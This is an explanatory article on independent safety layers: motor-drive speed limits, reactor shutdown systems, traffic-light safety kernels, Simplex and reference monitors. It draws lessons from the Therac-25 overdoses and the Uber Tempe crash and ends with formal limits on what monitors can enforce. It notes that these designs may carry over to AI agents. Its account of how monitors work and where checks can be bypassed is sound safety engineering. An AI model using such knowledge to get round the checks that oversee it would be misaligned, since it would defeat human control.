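# Runtime safety monitors and safety kernels in machines and AI agents

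## What is an independent safety layer?

An independent safety layer is a part of a machine or computer system that enforces a few critical limits without relying on the component that decides what the system does. It usually sits close to the hardware that acts on the world, such as the power electronics of a motor or the control rods of a reactor. Engineers build these layers because the software above them has grown too large for anyone to prove correct. Examples include shutdown systems in nuclear plants, speed-limiting functions in motor drives, and fault detectors in traffic-light cabinets. It is an open question whether the same arrangement can work for an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts in a loop by calling software tools.

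### One motor, two checks

Suppose a technician has opened the guard of a packaging machine to adjust its rollers. While the guard is open, the rollers may turn at no more than 60 revolutions per minute, but a planning program still working through its job list commands 900. The command first goes to a second program, the supervisor, which checks the speed against the limit and should refuse it. If the supervisor lets the command through, it reaches the drive, the power electronics that feed current to the motor. The drive checks the speed against the limit again before any current flows.

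The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, describes machines that people must sometimes operate with the protective equipment disabled, and drive makers sell built-in functions for that case. In NORD's *Functional Safety*, "safe limited speed" means that the drive monitors the motor's speed during setup and shuts down if the speed exceeds the limit. The shutdown usually uses "safe stop 1", which slows the motor in a controlled way and then applies "safe torque off" to prevent it from producing torque. According to Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017), the drive is a good place for this because it is the final link before torque and often has fast, accurate measurements of the motor's speed.

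The drive has to compare each commanded speed with its own copy of the limit, even if the supervisor has already checked it. If the drive skipped this comparison whenever the supervisor had marked a command as "checked", it would be relying on the software it is there to guard against. The supervisor may have wrongly used the limit for a closed guard, or a fault may have altered the speed after the supervisor checked it. A service laptop plugged into the drive may also send marked commands that never went through the supervisor. In all of these cases, the drive would accept a wrong speed because the command carried the mark.

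Computer security specialists faced the same problem early. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) warned that networked computers accepted one another's messages as valid on the questionable assumption that the sender was secure, so someone who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

In 2022 a user of ros2_control, a software framework that connects control programs to robot hardware, asked on a forum how to make it enforce joint limits. AndyZe (2022) replied that the framework's trajectory controller did not enforce them, and that MoveIt, the motion planner above it, was the module that kept motions within them. A program that sent trajectories straight to the controller would therefore have bypassed the limits. The change log from ROS, the wider robotics project, shows that developers added limit enforcement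 to the framework in April 2025. Users can still turn it off for one joint or for the whole robot, according to ros2_control's *joint limiting*. That makes it a weaker protection than a limit inside the drive, which the robot's configuration files do not control.

### The parts of a control system

Most control systems are arranged roughly like the packaging machine. At the top, supervisory software plans jobs and sets targets. Below it, a controller turns the targets into commands, often many times a second. At the bottom, actuators such as motors, valves, heaters or magnets turn the commands into physical effects.

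The line between the upper two levels is often blurred, and for safety it matters more which component makes the decision. "Controller" is therefore also the general word for whatever decides what the system does next, whether a program, a person, a learned policy or an AI model. In the packaging machine, the controller is the planner. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a case where it is a hospital patient. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to get more of a potentially lethal painkiller from a pump. The pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does, even though nobody can verify the patient.

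A *limit* is a condition on the system's state or commands that must always hold. Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, wrote down the limits for two real systems. They found 42 for an experimental brain surgery device that uses six superconducting coils to pull a small magnetic "seed" through the patient's brain. A preliminary count for the University of Virginia's two-megawatt research reactor found 43. Most of their examples fit on one line. The seed must not move faster than 2 millimetres per second, and the X-ray dose over an operation must stay below 100 millirem. Operators must not withdraw the reactor's control rods faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. None of these limits depends on what the surgeon or the reactor operator is trying to achieve.

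A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For the surgical device it is zero current in the coils, and for the reactor it is a "scram", the rapid insertion of the control rods. The *monitor* is the part of a safety layer that observes state or commands and detects when the system is about to break a limit. An *interlock* is simpler and blocks one particular action until some condition holds. At the Virginia reactor, an instrument had to register at least two counts per second before anyone could withdraw a safety rod. A *safety kernel* is a small trusted software component through which every safety-relevant command must pass. A *fallback* is the simple, verified action or controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes.

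A system can have safety layers at more than one level. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes a hardware unit that sits outside the traffic-light controller and checks the signals themselves. If two conflicting directions show green, the unit forces the lights into a flashing mode. It can catch a short circuit that lights the wrong lamp, which a check on the controller's commands would miss because the commands were correct.

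Ammann nevertheless proposed a safety kernel inside the controller too, because the hardware unit applies the same minimum delay, 2.6 seconds, at every intersection. A traffic engineer may have decided that one intersection needs six seconds before the next green, with four seconds of yellow and two of red in all conflicting directions. If the controller allows only five, the hardware unit accepts the command. The kernel holds the settings for that intersection and can reject it. The kernel also stops the bad command before drivers see any effect, and can log the event as a software defect. In general, a check close to the actuator is harder to get around, but it often has less information about what is safe in the particular case.

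### Blocking, replacing and shutting down

Safety layers differ in what they do after they detect a problem, and the differences matter when something goes wrong.

Some layers block unsafe commands. In the surgical device, a request for coil current must lie between −100 and +100 amperes, so a kernel can refuse a request for 150. Some blocks only delay a command. For example, an X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before an "on" command takes effect. Blocking leaves the controller in charge with little disruption, but it works only where doing nothing is safe. One of the Virginia reactor's limits required the regulating rod's position to be adjusted at least once per second. If the controller froze and sent no commands, it would break this limit without giving the layer anything to block.

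Other layers replace the command with a different one. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, part of the documentation for the PR2 research robot, describes software that reduces an excessive command to the permitted force. If a joint is already moving too fast, the software applies a damping force to slow it. A layer can also replace the whole controller. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on control laws from the older 747, which by Sha's account had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback must keep it flying. The drawback of replacement is that the machine does something its controller did not command, and the higher-level software may rely on wrong information about what the machine is doing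 until it detects the change.

Shutting down is the easiest response to design, because nobody has to work out what a good command would have been. The reactor scrams if measured power passes 125% of the maximum or if cooling flow drops below 3,400 litres per minute, whatever the cause. Motor drives mostly work this way too, although the international standard for drive safety often describes this as "limiting" a speed. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* explains that the drive does this by stopping the motor once the speed passes the limit. Shutdown can also be dangerous. Ammann counts an interruption of service at a traffic light as a safety concern in its own right.

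### Why keep the layer small and separate?

One of the two main arguments for the design is that people can verify a small component where they cannot verify a large one. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) report in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* that the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario have about 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, while its control system has more than 500,000. They argue that verification gets exponentially harder with size, which would make the control system far more than ten times as hard to check.

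The shutdown software is also simpler line for line. Most of it compares a measured value with a fixed limit. Once a shutdown starts, it normally runs to the end, so the software rarely needs logic to alter a shutdown in progress. The control software, by contrast, has to adjust the chain reaction continually to hold it steady at the highest safe power.

Wassyng and colleagues caution that lines of code are a crude measure of complexity, and they use the figures only to show the difference in scale. They also hold that separation does not reduce the total complexity of a plant. Someone still has to work out which limits keep a reactor safe. That analysis is hard, and whether the scientific software behind it is correct is still a research topic. But engineers can do this work in advance, and the part that has to function in an emergency is short enough to check thoroughly.

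The other argument for a separate safety layer is that it makes control software easier to change. When a system mixes control and safety, engineers have to show after every change to the control software that the safety functions still work. A separate layer removes most of that work. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the problem with an anecdote. A company's research department found a way to improve yield and quality that needed only minor software changes. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down and cost thousands of dollars.

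Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one, but if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version can determine the output. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They developed Simplex, an architecture that lets engineers replace a controller while the plant is running, even if the new one contains errors.

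Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whichever fast program is used, and would be correct even if a person did the sorting by hand. The proof covers the wrapper and the slow program and assumes nothing about the fast one, so engineers don't have to redo it when the fast one changes.

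In physical systems, the old safety argument applies to a new controller only if the old limits still cover the dangers. If the upgrade also brings a heavier robot arm or a stronger drug, engineers have to work out the limits again.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers separated safety from control well before computer scientists had a theory of it. Wassyng and colleagues write that physical separation has been a standard requirement in the process industries for decades. Canadian rules require complete separation between a nuclear plant's safety systems and its control systems. Wassyng and colleagues reported that by 2012 manufacturers were pressing to relax such rules.

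The theory came from computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of the legitimate users might be malicious. It proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to reach data, devices or other programs, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what is authorized. The monitor must be small enough to test completely. The panel called its software part a "security kernel".

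*A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) offers an analogy in which untrusted clerks in locked-off offices fetch secret folders from vaults that they can reach only through a guarded hallway. The clerks do not need to be honest as long as the guard does the job properly and there are no side doors.

Several researchers then asked whether a kernel could prevent accidents as well as leaks. Ammann traces the proposals back to a 1983 paper by Nancy Leveson and colleagues, *Design for Safe Software*. In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), Rushby concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which the system does something it should not. Knight and Wika note that other designs of the period offered safety services that worked if the application used them properly, while Rushby's kernel would enforce its rules regardless of what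 the application did. Wika and Knight developed such a kernel in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994), drawing on their work on the brain-surgery device. That work convinced them that a kernel would have to run alongside a large amount of potentially unreliable software.

Simplex developed separately, among control engineers, and Lui Sha named its principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A security kernel decides which requests may pass. Simplex also needs a backup to take over when a command is rejected, because a plant or an aircraft needs a continuous stream of commands. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The wider practice, now called *runtime assurance*, keeps an unverified controller safe during operation by checking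 it and overriding it when needed.

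## What goes wrong when the controller is trusted to keep its own limits?

While researchers were working out the first safety kernels, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) was moving safety checks out of separate hardware and into the control program of its radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25. AECL brought the machine to market in late 1982. It is known to have massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of the US and Canadian regulators.

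### How the Therac-25 broke its own limit

The Therac-25 used one electron beam in two ways. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration before the electrons entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the beam hit a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that the beam current had to be about 100 times greater than for electron treatment. A rotating turntable carried the magnets, the target and the filter, and moved the right equipment into the beam's path. A third turntable position held only a mirror and a light, which helped the operator aim with the beam off.

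The critical limit was that the strong beam must never fire unless the target and filter were in place. Without them, a patient due a typical dose of about 200 rads could receive many thousands.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had the same hazard. Its designers had added a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and kept the older machine's protection. Independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread, and mechanical interlocks guarded other functions. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The program that moved the turntable now also monitored it, reading its position from three microswitches and deciding whether that position was safe.

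In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen, which told her that the beam was ready. The fault had occurred in the few seconds this took:

1. Once the operator had entered a beam type, the program looked up the matching settings, in this case those for X-rays. It then began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
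2. The program was supposed to watch for corrections during those eight seconds. But after the first of several short delays it cleared the flag that made it look, so it missed any later correction.
3. A separate task controlled the turntable. It used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The program went ahead with the strong X-ray settings. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, it had no check that would have detected the mismatch.

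The beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, so the screen showed 6 units of radiation when the operator had asked for 202. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could trigger the fault at will, and they found that it appeared only when she edited quickly.

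The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program did contain a check on the turntable's position. During set-up, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Another task checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the program skipped the check and turned on the full beam. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

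The Yakima case is the more instructive of the two for designing safety layers. The programmer had identified the right limit, and the program nearly always enforced it. But the check depended on a variable that another part of the same program kept changing, so an error in that part could disable the check.

### The same fault with the circuits in place

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the failures to the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20,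 however, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

Accident research rarely offers such a clear comparison, although the two machines differed in other ways and the comparison covers only the editing fault. The circuits protected patients from an error that nobody knew about, but they also helped to keep it hidden. Fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired its Therac-20, and AECL had meanwhile reused some of the Therac-20's routines in a machine without the circuits.

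AECL had several chances to add an independent check. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended a sensor, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January. AECL instead modified the microswitches and the software that read them. It claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never reproduced the fault. Four of the six known overdoses came after the consultant's report.

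The sensor might not have prevented all four. In Tyler the turntable was in the correct position for the prescribed electron treatment, but the beam was wrong. A position check would have helped only if it also compared the position with the beam's actual strength.

AECL eventually added a "single-pulse shutdown" circuit that measured the radiation itself. The accelerator delivered its beam in pulses, and detectors in the beam's path measured each one. The original software shut off the high voltage only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. The new circuit compared each pulse with a fixed threshold and, after a single pulse above it, blocked the trigger for the next one, whatever the software commanded. Only administrative staff could reset it. The circuit needed no information about the prescription, the turntable or the reason for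 the excess. It still let one dangerous pulse through, so it could limit an overdose but not entirely prevent one. AECL also installed the position sensor and a hardware interlock on the turntable.

AECL had proposed the circuit in June 1986, in response to the Tyler accidents, but had not yet installed it in Yakima when the second fault caused an overdose there. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's quality assurance manager told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented that overdose too. The company had been overconfident before, but the claim is plausible, because a limit on radiation per pulse does not depend on which bug causes the excess. By then the FDA had stopped trying to make the machine safe by fixing individual bugs, and it concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation.

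### The test car in Tempe

Unlike the Therac-25, which never had the older machine's circuits, the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had an independent safety function. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Volvo's factory equipment included automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. This braking system was active when a person drove, but the car's engineers had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

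Volvo and Uber had two reasons for switching off Volvo's system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems. These were real engineering problems, but switching off Volvo's system left Uber's software to decide alone when to brake in an emergency, with the operator as the only backup.

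The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's records show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, with a predicted path outside the car's lane |
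| 1.5 | 44 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Two design decisions explain most of this sequence. Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

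The other decision was to delay and limit emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after it detected an emergency. The delay was meant to give the operator time to act, but the software did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding its own cap on deceleration, which was about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Braking within the cap could not prevent this collision, so the software planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about one second before impact.

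Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly because a slower car would have given her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could handle pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

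The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the disabled braking. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber had removed another layer about five months earlier, when it went from two operators per car to one.

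When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left Volvo's braking on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had settled which system's braking command takes priority. Uber had also rewritten its software, and in its own simulation the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. A better controller could therefore also have prevented this crash, but Volvo's system was already in the car and did not depend on Uber's engineers to anticipate jaywalkers.

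### Was the missing layer the cause?

Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, but they objected to explaining the accidents by a single cause. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook *Safeware*, Leveson lists about a dozen causes, including overconfidence in software and poor follow-up of accident reports. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

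AECL also told hospitals that it knew of no similar injuries, although it knew of some. After the first Yakima overdose, in December 1985, the staff ruled out a malfunction. The medical physicist there later said this was partly because AECL's letter had reported an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

These failings are a large part of why the interlock was missing. AECL turned down three requests for an independent check because it believed its own analysis. Uber had no safety division when it decided to run its cars without Volvo's braking. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. An independent layer can protect people from a careless organization's software, but that organization usually decides whether the layer gets built and stays switched on.

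Both designs also relied on a person as the last safeguard. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The only dose reading she had was wrong, and the machine often stopped for trivial reasons. A Therac-25 at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In Tempe, the operator had completed the same route 73 times under computer control. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

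Independent protection was missing in both accidents, so they cannot show how often such protection works, how it fails, or how often it intervenes needlessly. Uber delayed its own braking to avoid needless interventions.

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) returned to the case 30 years later and found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them. Her larger complaint was that most safety standards concentrate on whether code meets its requirements, the statements of what software is supposed to do. She argued that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors played a direct part.

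The Tempe crash fits her description better. Uber's system reported no faults and behaved as its engineers had designed it to. If they had built a separate braking monitor from the same requirements, it too would have failed to account for a pedestrian in the middle of the block. Volvo's braking was useful because different engineers had decided what it should react to.

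## What can a safety kernel guarantee, and what can it not?

In the Yakima overdose, the Therac-25's program skipped a correct safety check because another part of the program had changed a variable the check depended on. In 1972, Anderson's panel had described how to avoid this kind of mistake when it set three requirements for its reference monitor. The requirements apply equally to a safety kernel that checks commands to a machine, and some developers of safety layers for AI agents now claim to meet them.

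### Three requirements for the check

Every action must pass the check before it reaches the protected system. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement *complete mediation* in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were skeptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. They also applied the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The service laptop plugged into the packaging machine's drive is a maintenance path. Anderson notes that if designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.

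Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify who sent each request. For example, Ammann writes that a traffic-light controller may refuse a change that arrives over the network but accept the same change from a person at the front panel.

The check must also be tamper-proof, so that other software cannot alter its code or its data. The Therac-25's check failed on this point.

The last requirement is that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that errors in a protective mechanism go unnoticed in normal use, because people rarely attempt forbidden actions in normal use. Testing alone also cannot show that a critical system is good enough. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, calculates that to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, engineers would have to watch the system run without failure for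 about a billion hours, or more than 114,000 years. They therefore have to rely largely on inspecting the software and proving that it has the required properties, which is much easier when the software is small.

Anderson describes an operating system of the time, GCOS III, that failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data outside that area, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it.

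Even a mechanism that meets all three requirements depends on working hardware. Rushby describes a weapon that would fire only after it received many independent code sequences. Analysts put the chance of accidental authorization below one in 2⁴²⁹. But because of how the program compared the codes, a single processor bit stuck at zero would have made every comparison succeed.

### Which limits can a kernel enforce?

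The three requirements describe the mechanism but not which limits it can enforce. Rushby addressed that question in *Kernels for Safety?*, and Ammann summarizes the answer as two conditions.

A safety kernel can guarantee a limit only if the limit is stated in variables that the kernel controls. A kernel that passes every command to a reactor's control rods can limit how fast the rods withdraw, but it cannot directly guarantee that the core stays cool, because the temperature also depends on things outside the kernel. Engineers have to translate the danger into something the system can control. In air traffic control, for instance, whether two planes collide depends partly on how alert the pilots are. Rushby's survey explains that the control system's task is therefore to keep the planes a set distance apart, such as two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

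A kernel cannot detect a mistake in this translation, and such mistakes are common. Rushby cites a study of 197 potentially serious faults found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Only three were coding errors, and the other 194 were problems in the specifications.

The other condition is that nothing outside the kernel can make the limit false. Rushby writes this as a formula:

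∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

Here *op* is the set of all operations that any part of the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel. The star means all sequences of those operations, in any order and of any length. α is one such sequence, and P is the limit. The limit holds after every possible sequence, including those with bugs, pointless repetition or an attacker's commands, so the guarantee does not depend on what the controller is trying to do.

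Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one, so the proof works in steps:

1. Engineers show that the limit holds when the system starts.
2. They show that each kernel operation preserves the limit if it held before.
3. They show that operations outside the kernel cannot change any variable in the limit, and so cannot break it.

The limit then holds after any number of operations. The third step fails if other software can write to the kernel's variables, so the proof depends on the kernel being tamper-proof.

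A proof about the design may also miss extra behaviour in the code. Software proofs usually show that each layer does everything the layer above it needs, but not that it does nothing else. In Rushby's example, a lower layer that also copies files to places they should not go would pass such a proof. Engineers therefore have to verify that the finished implementation does nothing forbidden.

### A kernel for a traffic light

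Ammann applied both conditions to a traffic light. Drivers know the basic rules, but the controller's source code can exceed 10 megabytes, partly because it must handle road sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles. Ammann cites a study of traffic-light programs in which most versions contained hidden safety-critical faults.

For each direction of traffic, Ammann's kernel stores the colour of the light and the time it last changed. It also stores one of three modes. "Normal operation" is the usual cycle, "automatic flash" is a planned flashing pattern, and "start-up flash" is both the initial state and the error state. The kernel also records the time of any error.

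The traffic engineer lists which directions conflict and sets two durations for each direction. The yellow time can be 3 to 25.5 seconds. The clearance time, which is how long a light must have been red before conflicting traffic gets a green, can be 0 to 25.5 seconds. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum time of between 6 and 16 seconds.

The kernel maintains four limits:

- In normal operation and automatic flash, at least one of any two conflicting directions is red.
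- Outside start-up flash, a red light can change only after every conflicting direction has been red for its clearance time.
- In normal operation, a yellow light can change only after its full yellow time.
- After an error, the lights stay in start-up flash for at least the minimum time.

The rest of the controller cannot set a light directly. It can only request one of seven operations, and the kernel checks the conditions for each:

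| Operation | When the kernel allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn green | Normal operation; this light is red, and all conflicting lights have been red for their clearance times | The light turns green |
| Turn yellow | Normal operation; this light is green | The light turns yellow |
| Turn red | Normal operation; this light has been yellow for its full yellow time | The light turns red |
| Begin normal operation | From automatic flash, or from start-up flash if no error is outstanding | All lights turn red and their timers restart |
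| Begin automatic flash | Normal operation; all lights have been red for their clearance times | The planned flashing pattern starts |
| Register error | At any time | Start-up flash begins and the kernel records the time |
| Clear error | The minimum flashing time since the error has passed | The error is cleared, but the lights keep flashing |

The table makes the proof short. In normal operation, only "turn red" can change a yellow light, and it requires the full yellow time, so the third limit holds. Only "turn green" and "begin automatic flash" can change a red light, and both require the clearance time. Only "clear error" can end an error, and it requires the minimum flashing time. The first limit holds because no operation can result in two conflicting lights both being non-red. Ammann gives these arguments as informal sketches rather than machine-checked proofs. A separate formal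 analysis found that the specification failed to rule out a direction that conflicts with itself and would therefore have to stay red forever.

Ammann's first draft also required a minimum green time before a light could turn yellow. He removed this rule because a short green is not dangerous, and an approaching emergency vehicle may need one. If the rule had stayed in the kernel, the controller could not have overridden it for an ambulance.

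To show what the kernel would catch, Ammann uses a faulty traffic-light controller that Nancy Leveson and colleagues had published. The controller changes the east–west light from green to yellow to red, then turns the north–south light green. Later it tries to switch north–south straight from green to red and turn east–west green again. The kernel blocks the change to red because the north–south light has not been yellow, and it blocks the east–west green because north–south is still green. This prevents a collision, but if the controller does nothing else, the east–west drivers will wait indefinitely.

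The kernel can also enforce the settings of a particular intersection, such as the one that needs four seconds of yellow and two of red. If the controller requests a conflicting green five seconds after the first light turns yellow, the kernel refuses because that light has been red for only one of the required two seconds. The hardware unit would accept the change at that point because its universal minimum is 2.6 seconds.

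The kernel's guarantee covers only the colours stored in its memory. If a short circuit lights two conflicting green signals, the stored colours still satisfy every limit, and only the hardware unit can detect the conflict. That unit also detects power spikes and low voltage. Ammann keeps both layers because the hardware unit, the lowest layer, catches dangers from the most causes but has the least information about the intersection.

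### A kernel among unreliable software

A security kernel is essentially a stripped-down operating system, so all other software has to run on top of it. Wika and Knight had a harder problem with their brain-surgery device, because even the system software around their kernel might be unreliable.

The kernel's designers put only some safety rules into it, choosing them by how critical each rule was and whether moving it there would make the kernel and the other software simpler and easier to verify. Writing a new kernel for every machine would be expensive, so they looked for general types of rule that engineers could adapt by filling in numbers. A bound on a commanded value, for example, could limit the current in a surgical device's coils or the speed of a reactor's control rods. A translation program would then generate the kernel from the completed rules.

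Wika's 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, examined the approach using the surgical device and the University of Virginia's reactor. Wika concluded that a kernel can enforce a significant set of rules, those directly related to operating the device. This fits Rushby's condition about variables. A kernel can keep the coil current within bounds because the current commands pass through it, but it cannot check whether the surgeon has chosen the right path through the brain. Wika also found that the kernel could keep enforcing its rules when certain other components failed. The work showed that such a kernel is feasible, which is weaker evidence than years of use on patients would provide.

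### Why a kernel cannot make things happen

Rushby distinguishes faults of commission, such as turning two conflicting traffic lights green, from faults of omission, such as never giving east–west drivers a green light. A kernel can prevent some faults of commission, but not faults of omission.

A kernel influences the software above it mainly by leaving out certain operations. If the kernel offers no way to produce two conflicting green lights, no program above it can produce them. But offering a way to turn a light green does not make any program use it. All four of Ammann's limits would still hold if every light stayed red forever. A kernel can also enforce the order of steps, such as "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot ensure that the program responsible for aiming aims correctly.

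Engineers can sometimes arrange a system so that an omission leaves it safe. In an example Rushby takes from Leveson, a reactor's protection program compares several measurements with their limits and marks those that are too high as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. The obvious program starts with every measurement unmarked, so if it stalls halfway, it may never mark a dangerous one. A safer program starts with every measurement marked as tripped and removes a mark only after confirming the value is below its limit. If this program stalls, the reactor may shut down needlessly, but it will not keep running in a dangerous state.

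Saltzer and Schroeder likewise recommend refusing access to data by default and listing what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which users quickly notice, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden usually allows something it shouldn't and may go unnoticed. But refusing by default is safe only if the system has a safe state to stay in, and an aircraft in flight has none.

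### What can a monitor enforce by stopping a program?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) generalized Rushby's conclusion and made it precise. It covers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such mechanisms include security kernels, firewalls and most protection built into operating systems and hardware.

Such a monitor sees only the steps taken so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each run of the program can be judged on its own, and only if every violation happens at a definite step after which nothing can repair it. If Γ is the set of permitted runs, the second requirement is:

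σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i: ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if every run that breaks it does so by some particular step, after which no continuation can make the run permitted. Such rules require that nothing bad ever happens, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to store whether a read has taken place. Before the first read it allows everything, and afterwards it stops the program if it tries to send a message. Complete mediation is again the difficulty, because the monitor has to recognize every way of reading a file or sending a message, including obscure ones.

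A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. But the seller can obey this rule by stopping work altogether. The monitor cannot enforce the stronger rule that every paying customer eventually gets the service, because the seller might still deliver, no matter how long the customer has waited.

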